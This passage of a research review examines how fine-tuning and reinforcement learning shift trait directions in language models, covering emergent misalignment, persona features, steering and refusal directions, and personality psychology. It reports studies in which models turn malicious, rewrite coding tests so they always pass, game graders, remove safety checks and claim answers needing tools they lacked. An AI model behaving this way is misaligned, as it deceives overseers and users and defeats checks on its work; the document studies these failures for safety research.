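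A lasting direction is weak evidence of how strongly a model has the trait. At the end of pretraining, OLMo-3 scored between 1.3 and 1.9 out of 100 for evil without steering, depending on the format, even though its evil direction had been usable for almost the whole run. A persistence direction could last just as long in a model that gives up at the first error. None of the four traits is a goal-pursuit trait, and the humour direction was slow to develop, so a persistence direction may not follow the same schedule as the evil direction.

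### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning experiments give better evidence about changes in level. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained unmentioned security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain it.

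*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the effect from training on bad advice in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers. A reward, being a single number, contains far less information than a set of example answers, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training draws on a representation of misalignment the model already has.

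To look for that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They picked 1,000 features whose activation had risen after fine-tuning and steered the model with each. A "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, controlled misalignment most strongly. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed them. The change in its activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the fine-tuning datasets they compared.

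The feature became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test at that level. So a trait's level can change before behaviour does, as would happen if malicious answers appeared only once the trait passed some threshold.

Other groups found similar structures in open models. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who extracted one direction from the misaligned answers of a fine-tuned model. Removing that direction made many different misaligned models more aligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that misaligned fine-tuning in four models amplified features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm and suppressed features for the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers in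 up to 62% of cases. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin argue that the spread occurs because shifting the model along an existing "evil" direction reduces training error faster than learning only to write insecure code. In the simplest case, training adds the same multiple of the direction to every activation, which amounts to permanent steering. The trait then rises equally on coding questions and on questions about marriage, which would be a change of trait in a strong sense.

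Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the structure exists before the harmful training. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful, so the content of the answers couldn't explain the difference in activations. In each of four domains, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The sets overlapped far more than random ones would (0.51 against 0.0008, where 1 is complete overlap).

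Other researchers had trained three versions of this model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. These versions had also shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for a random comparison.

Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the model's activations at different times:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% of answers misaligned |
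| Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned |
| Removing random directions throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% misaligned |
| Removing the directions after fine-tuning | misalignment falls by about a third |
| Adding the directions to the original model | up to 45.4% misaligned |

These results are strong evidence that the directions help cause emergent misalignment in this model. But removing them during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice itself, so the intervention may have blocked the ability to play any bad character. Removing them after training left about two-thirds of the misalignment, so a monitor that tracked only these directions might miss much of it.

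When Nadaf prevented the weights from being updated along the directions, misalignment was almost unchanged, at 26.6% against 26.7%. Changes elsewhere in the weights can evidently still shift the activations along these directions, so describing training's effect as a constant push along the direction is also too simple.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that the shift depends on the method of training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights, whose rank limits how complex the change can be. They compared the average change in the model's activations with a direction for misalignment:

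| Method | Cosine with the misalignment direction |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 |

Misaligned answers became rarer as the LoRA rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, and full fine-tuning produced almost none. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that low-capacity training reuses the existing persona, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. But the cosines are small. A cosine of 0.17 means that only about 3% of the squared length of the change lies along the direction. The direction also came from the LoRA models' own misaligned answers, which probably inflates the positive cosines.

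A second measurement shows that emergent misalignment here isn't just the loss of earlier safety training. All the fine-tuned assistants, including those trained on secure code, moved back towards the pretrained model to a similar degree, but only LoRA on insecure code moved them towards the misalignment direction.

Steering a model during training can also have the opposite effect to steering it afterwards. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. They suggest that training compensates for the steering. This compensation would remain once the steering stopped, leaving the model further along the direction than before. Chen, Arditi and colleagues did the reverse in *Persona Vectors*. They steered a model towards a trait during training, which kept it from acquiring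 that trait.

Two other papers suggest that fine-tuning may do more than strengthen an existing trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), models were trained on number sequences written by a steered model. Within 1,000 training steps, their activations had shifted along the steering vector, even when that vector was random, so a shift along a direction doesn't prove that the direction corresponds to a real trait. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also makes a model worse at keeping different personas distinct. If so, some of the change would be damage to the model's whole range of personas rather than a move towards a single harmful one.

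### How far the change carries over

A change in behavior on tasks unrelated to the training is the best evidence that training has altered something like a trait. These are the rates of misaligned answers to general questions after fine-tuning. Studies use different judges and scoring rules, so small differences between their rates don't mean much.

| Model and training | Questions | Misaligned answers | Source |
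|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 8 selected | 20% | Betley and colleagues, cited by Nadaf |
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 48 chosen in advance | 6% | Betley and colleagues, cited by Nadaf |
| Qwen2.5-32B, bad medical advice, full fine-tuning | 8 selected | 22% | Drake and Eberstadt |
| Qwen2.5-32B, insecure code, LoRA | 8 selected | 3.4% | Drake and Eberstadt |
| Qwen2.5-32B, insecure code, full fine-tuning | 8 selected | 0.3% | Drake and Eberstadt |
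| GPT-4o and o3-mini, reward hacking | 44 | 0% | Wang and colleagues |

The carry-over is partial, since even the most affected models in the table gave aligned answers most of the time. It also varied by question. Nadaf's fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in 58 of 83 groups of questions, and the rate per group ranged from zero to nearly half. An equal shift in level on every question could still produce this pattern, because it would push only some questions past the point where the answer turns malicious. Comparing projections question by question would show whether the level shifted evenly.

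The misalignment score of zero for reward hacking leaves out some worrying behavior, because Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if it is malicious, illegal or unethical, and explicitly exclude a desire for more power. On narrower tests, both models became more likely to claim to have found answers that required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. The toxic persona feature was also more active in the GPT-4o version than in a comparison model that hadn't learned to cheat. Learning to cheat on code therefore led to related misconduct, but not to general malice. This is better evidence about rule-bending than the answers about robbing banks.

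How long such changes appear to last depends on the test. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on only 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which suggests the trait was not very stable. However, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning hid misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training. Such a model still has a conditional disposition, which an average over general questions would not detect.

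### Before and after reinforcement learning

Models increasingly learn to act as agents through reinforcement learning, which rewards results and could plausibly strengthen persistence or rule-bending. A search in October 2026 found measurements of trait directions before and after such training for single coding answers, but none for agents working over many turns. The search was brief, so such measurements may exist.

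In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, rewrite the coding tests that determined their reward. At first the models rewrote the tests, but their solutions still failed. They then tried honest solutions for a while, and after about 25 training steps they returned to cheating, this time with tests that always passed. On easier problems, where honest solutions earned enough reward, Phi-4-mini never returned to cheating, so the tendency to cheat depended partly on how much reward honest solutions earned during training.

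Wu and Tang extracted directions for taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated from pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with code. They then trained some models that could edit the tests and some that couldn't, and extracted the directions again. The new directions had cosines of at least 0.99 with the originals. The average projection on the shortcut direction rose along with cheating in the models that could edit the tests, and stayed flat in the others. The shortcut direction also ranked cheating answers above other answers 97% of the time, while directions for wordiness, formality and code style did little better than chance.

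This is close to a direct demonstration of a stable direction with a changing level, and for a trait related to rule-bending, but two features of the design weaken it. The directions were derived from the models' activations on fixed sentences, and a short course of training on code was unlikely to change how the models read those sentences. The projections were measured on the models' own answers, which contained more cheating as training went on, so they may reflect only the cheating already in the answers. A better measure of willingness to cheat would be the projection as each version of the model reads the same unfinished solution, just before the point where it could edit the tests.

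Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, measured the behaviour of agents that work over many turns. They first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that prohibited gaming evaluations, required honesty and included a preference for certain cheeses. They then used reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded cheating. In the original model, without the constitution training, this reinforcement learning raised cheating on new coding tasks with contradictory tests from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat on such tasks, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating.

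The training carried over much less to dissimilar tasks. On written tasks with an exploitable grading rule, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases, the original model cheated only slightly more often than before. The models with the constitution still cheated less than the original model did after the same training. Their rule against gaming evaluations therefore still had some effect on writing tasks after it had failed on coding tasks. Projecting activations onto a rule-bending direction for both kinds of task, before and after the training, could show whether the projection rose only on coding tasks or also rose on writing tasks without yet changing what the models wrote.

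## What theory allows one to infer from a direction

Comparing projections before and after training, or on two kinds of task, is informative only if the direction represents the trait. The usual evidence for this is that steering along the direction changes behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that such evidence can't be enough, because many different vectors have the same effect on what a model writes.

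### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and only the first affects an agent's persistence, measured by how many attempts it makes. Steering with (1,0) and steering with (1,5) both raise the first coordinate by 1, so they have identical effects on behaviour, but the cosine between them is only 1/√26, or about 0.2. The cosine can also be negative: (1,2) and (1,−2) have identical effects and a cosine of −0.6. A researcher who extracted (1,0) from coding tasks and (1,5) from negotiations might infer from the low cosine that the model represents persistence differently in the two settings, even though the directions have the same first coordinate, which is the only one that affects persistence.

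The general argument approximates the effect of a small amount of steering by a straight line:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $o(h)$ the logits for the next token and $\alpha$ the steering coefficient. $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. If a vector $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, then $Jv_0 = 0$ and

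$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

so $v + v_0$ steers exactly as $v$ does. Adding any multiple of $v_0$ works equally well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. In the example, $v_0$ is (0,1).

Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the later layers are smooth enough for this approximation, that the prompts vary enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that steering can affect the output at all. These assumptions are mild, but the argument also depends on the existence of a $v_0$. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a few thousand coordinates per activation could in principle have none, because every direction might affect some logit. They reply that many directions probably have very small effects, which makes the equivalence approximate. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another.

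Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of how many directions are inert doesn't settle this. Over 200 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's activations varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activations can't vary along more than 199 dimensions, so most would have looked empty in any case. Pushing activations along a dimension may also affect the output even if they rarely vary along it, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the dimensions with little variation are the same ones that have no effect on the output.

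Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the claim by steering Llama and Qwen2.5-3B for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. To each steering vector they added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Scores from automatic classifiers hardly changed, with an average effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. This test is demanding only if the steering vector is also short. They define the steering vector as a raw difference between averages, which can be much longer than 1. If its length is 10, the new vector has a cosine of 0.995 to the original. In a later test on prompts like those used for extraction, the effect size reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to variable classifier scores, but Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so more variable scores would normally make the effect size smaller.

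A second comparison is closer to the example of (1,2) and (1,−2). For each trait, they steered with the usual mean-difference vector and with the axis along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores differed by at most d = 0.25. The scores could also be similar because neither vector had much effect, and these figures don't include the comparison with the unsteered model needed to check this.

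The outputs were not strictly identical. An added vector as long as the steering vector moved the next-token logits 54% to 105% as far as the steering had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that this shift was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between the logits when steering with $v$ and when steering with a random vector. But an unrelated vector would give a ratio of about 0.71 anyway. If $v$ and a random vector each move the logits by a distance $b$ in unrelated directions, adding the random vector to $v$ moves them by $b$, and replacing $v$ with it moves them by $\sqrt{2}\,b$. All five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73, so the added vectors evidently changed what Qwen was likely to write, though they had little effect on the trait score.

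The experiments therefore support only a weaker claim than the theorem's, that vectors pointing in different directions can change a trait score by similar amounts. Braun's vectors from different prompt formats and the evil vectors from different kinds of text are further examples. The weaker claim is enough to show that successful steering doesn't identify one direction as the trait, and that a low cosine between vectors from two contexts doesn't prove the trait has changed. It doesn't make steering less useful. Venkatesh and Kurapath call the limitation "representational, not functional", since their vectors still changed behaviour as intended.

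This matters more for measuring a trait than for controlling it. In the example, the activations (2,0) and (2,3) lead to the same behaviour, and both have a projection of 2 on (1,0). On (1,5), their projections are 0.39 and 3.33. The projection on a vector that steers perfectly can therefore change a lot when the tendency hasn't changed at all, so success at steering doesn't show that a direction can measure whether a trait's level is stable.

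Researchers can narrow down the candidates by testing the parts of a vector separately. Adding (0,5) alone would have no effect, which would show that the second coordinate is unnecessary. They can also average vectors from different contexts. If three contexts give (1,5), (1,−4) and (1,−1), the average is (1,0), because the parts specific to each context cancel out. Real vectors won't cancel exactly, but partial cancellation may be why Gilg and colleagues' probe for preferences worked better on a new persona after training on four personas instead of one. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest looking for representations that stay the same across environments, though they didn't test whether this recovers a unique direction.

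### Adding a direction and removing it

Most steering experiments only add a direction. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, treat adding and removing as separate tests. Adding a direction shows whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it gives evidence about whether the behaviour depends on it. Removal takes out the activation's entire component along the direction:

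$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

A direction can pass the test of producing a behavior when raised but fail the test of stopping it when removed, or the reverse. Suppose an agent retries a failed command whenever either of two coordinates is high. Raising the first makes it retry, but removing the first doesn't stop it if the second is high. If the agent instead retries only when both are high, removing either one stops it, but raising only one may have no effect.

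Removal can also distinguish between vectors that are equivalent for steering. Suppose the activation is (2,0) and only the first coordinate affects behaviour, so that adding (1,0) or (1,5) has the same effect. Removing the direction (1,0) leaves (0,0), which eliminates the cause of the behaviour, while removing (1,5) leaves (1.92, −0.38), which barely changes the first coordinate.

Wang and colleagues applied both tests to two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first was the refusal of harmful requests that comes from safety training, and the second was refusal on instruction, where a prompt told the model to decline everything, including harmless physics questions. They extracted sets of one, two, three and five directions for each kind, and counted an intervention as successful only if the answers stayed coherent.

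For safety refusal, a single direction was enough to induce refusal of harmless questions and to suppress refusal of harmful ones. Several extraction methods produced directions that worked, which is consistent with the non-identifiability argument. When models refused because they were instructed to, even five directions didn't give reliable control. Removing them had little effect in Llama, and in Qwen it changed refusals but also damaged the answers. Removing the safety directions barely reduced instructed refusals, so the same behaviour can depend on different directions when it has different causes.

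The contrast between the two kinds of refusal may be partly due to how the directions were extracted. Wang and colleagues took the safety directions from the end of the request, before the model had answered, and the other directions from the end of a completed refusal or answer. *Where Steering Signals Come From* found that the best directions come from points where a model is about to produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues also tuned the layer and coefficient when adding directions, but used a default range of layers when removing them. The failure with five directions is therefore weak evidence that refusal on instruction needs more than five.

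The pair of tests would be informative for persistence and rule-bending, provided that removing a random direction has no similar effect:

| Adding the direction | Removing the direction | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| More persistence | Less persistence | The model normally uses this direction to persist in these tasks |
| More persistence | No change | Steering can produce persistence, but the usual kind has another source |
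| No change | Less persistence | Persistence needs the direction but also something else, or was already at its ceiling |
| No change | No change | The direction only accompanies persistence, or the intervention came at the wrong layer or time |

Nadaf's results for emergent misalignment fall between the first two rows, because adding the shared directions produced misalignment but removing them after fine-tuning only partly reduced it. For the agentic traits in Zeng and colleagues' audit, removing a direction would be more informative than adding it, because the scores had little room to rise. Removal could also help distinguish an agent's own persistence from its following of instructions. If removing a direction stopped an agent from retrying by default, but not when prompted to continue until the tests passed, the direction would control only the default tendency.

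Subtracting too much of a direction steers the model the opposite way instead of just removing the trait. Before Qwen's first test tampering in *Breaking Bad*, task badness accounted for about 6% of the typical size of an activation, while the weakest reported subtraction was 12.5%. Even this pushed the projection well past zero, so it doesn't show whether cheating required the ordinary level of task badness. Answers without the trait can have a projection well above zero, so setting the projection to their average would be a fairer test of removing the trait.

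### A disposition, a character or a passing state

Even a direction that passes both tests could be a disposition of the model, part of a character that the model plays, or a temporary state. Everitt and colleagues imply the first reading when they describe goal-directedness as an intrinsic property, and Bas and Novak state it outright in their claim about "primitive" drives. The best support for this reading is evidence that training can create tendencies that don't depend on the persona. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning pursue wins at chess and Go without any human characters to imitate. Enough reinforcement learning might give a language model such tendencies too.

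They also report an experiment that offers more direct support. They wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of its favourite tasks if a coin came up heads and one of its least favourite if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it. In one example, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The bias towards the preferred outcome held across 50 variants, while the pretrained version usually gave each outcome about 50%. The model was writing the user's words, so its preferences had affected more than what the Assistant says. However, it could also have been writing a story that turns out well for the Assistant, as an author might. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the question.

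Marks and colleagues favour the character reading, though not as a complete account. In their view, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines the one called the Assistant. In one of their examples, the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a story in which David gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job. To write this well, the model has to represent David's ambition, so a direction for ambition could be active even if neither the model nor the Assistant is ambitious.

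The strongest evidence for this reading is that models reuse the same representations for people in text and for the Assistant. For example, features for sycophancy and secrecy are active on text where people show those traits, and strengthening the features produces the same traits in the Assistant. The reading also explains why emergent misalignment is much weaker when the training prompts ask for the insecure code, since writing it on request suggests an obedient character rather than a malicious one.

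Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to arise from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. If they are right, directions extracted from ordinary text about people should help to detect it. But they also warn that representations reused from pre-training may just be easier to interpret than those created by post-training, in which case researchers would overlook the new ones. They describe a model trained to keep users engaged, which might learn to switch between personas until one succeeds. The model would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas had that goal, and a direction for a character's ambition would not detect it. Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of current assistants' behaviour, but less sure whether post-training also adds goals that belong to no persona.

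On the third reading, a direction measures a temporary state that depends on the context. Peiris takes this view of the emotion directions, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give it a mathematical form. They treat the model as holding a belief about whether a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, applies to the current text. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, and steering changes its prior probability. The log-odds of answering in line with the concept are

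$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the model's starting inclination, $m$ the steering coefficient and $N$ the number of examples in the prompt. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ give the strength of steering and of the examples, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less.

Suppose $b = -4$, $a = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the probability is 2% with no examples, 27% with nine, 50% with 16 and 73% with 25. Steering with a coefficient of 1 lowers the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to nine. A small amount of steering can therefore have almost no effect on the probability in one context and a large effect in another, even though it always adds the same amount to the log-odds.

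Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with yes/no questions about psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of nihilism. One question was about doing whatever it takes to get what one wants. After they fitted the constants, the formula predicted the model's average answers at new steering strengths (r = 0.98) and the number of examples at which the model would switch to the persona (r = 0.97). They found similar patterns in two other small models. However, steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, and the formula fails when steering is too strong.

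These results show how strongly context can affect behavior, but the formula is also compatible with a stable disposition, because the starting inclination $b$ and the susceptibility to examples $\gamma$ could both be stable properties of the model. An agent's own past moves are also part of its context. If they count as examples, a series of maximizing moves would make further maximizing more likely, which would fit the rising doses in *BioBlue*. This extension is a guess, since Bigelow and colleagues didn't study agents.

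The readings lead to different predictions about the level of a goal-pursuit trait:

| Reading | New task | New persona | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition of the model | Level stays about the same | Level stays about the same | Any change is similar in every persona |
| Character | Level stays about the same if the persona does | Level changes to suit the persona | Change depends on the persona, so a strategist may try harder while a slacker doesn't |
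| Passing state | Level follows events, such as repeated failures | Level stays about the same if the model's situation does | Level changes while the stakes are present, then returns |

Changing the persona doesn't cleanly separate the last two readings, because a persona prompt is also part of the context. *The Persona Selection Model* allows for this in its formal statement, which describes the Assistant as a distribution over personas that the conversation narrows further, and it explicitly doesn't claim that the Assistant is one consistent character. A better test is to keep the persona fixed while making the task harder. If activation along the direction rises with each failure and falls after a success, as it did for "desperate", the direction probably tracks a state.

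### Stable if-then patterns

Psychologists faced a similar choice between fixed traits and the effects of circumstances. They had expected people to keep roughly the same rank on a trait in every situation, so that the most conscientious student in class would also be the most conscientious at home. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recalls that studies often found otherwise. In 1929, Theodore Newcomb recorded how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp, and found an average correlation between situations of only about 0.14. When Mischel highlighted such results in a 1968 book, many psychologists read it as an attack on the idea of personality. In the debate that followed, psychologists treated evidence that situations affect behavior as evidence against personality, and vice versa.

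One response was to average each person's behaviour over many situations. This reveals stable differences but hides the situations in which the behaviour occurs. Mischel describes two people with the same average aggression. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly to those with power over him, and the other does the opposite. Two agents could likewise have the same average persistence even though only one behaves like a satisficer. That agent might keep trying after failures but stop once it reaches its target, while the other might give up after a failure but continue to improve a result that is already good enough.

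Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, tested whether such patterns are stable. Over six weeks at another summer camp, observers recorded how children aged seven to 13 behaved when another child teased or approached them, and when an adult warned, praised or punished them. Each child was observed for an average of 167 hours. Mischel and Shoda then measured each child's behaviour relative to what was usual in each situation. This removed the general effect of the situation, such as most children becoming more aggressive when teased.

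Mischel and Shoda found that children's behavior varied across situations in patterns that tended to repeat, though far from perfectly. Across two separate sets of observations, the average correlation between a child's two profiles was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. One child was unusually aggressive when an adult gave a warning, and another when a peer approached in a friendly way. If personality were only a fixed level plus noise, a child's deviations from that level wouldn't repeat. The patterns are therefore evidence for dispositions of the form "if this happens, then this person does that".

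They defined situations by features that could occur anywhere, such as a warning from an adult, instead of by places such as the dining hall. This distinction matters for research on models. "Coding" and "negotiation" are like places, as are the topics that Wei and colleagues used in their study of neurons. For an agent's persistence, the relevant features are more likely to be a failed attempt, a target already met, an available shortcut or an instruction to stop.

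An if-then pattern, unlike a pure framing effect, holds when the wording changes. To test for one, researchers could measure persistence in several models after events such as a failure message, then subtract the average across models for each event. If a model's remaining profile were the same in coding and in negotiation, and under several wordings, the model would have a stable pattern even if its trait level varied widely. If the profile changed whenever they rephrased the failure message, the apparent pattern would be an effect of the wording. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with other personas, because a stable profile wouldn't show whether the pattern belongs to the model or to the Assistant character.
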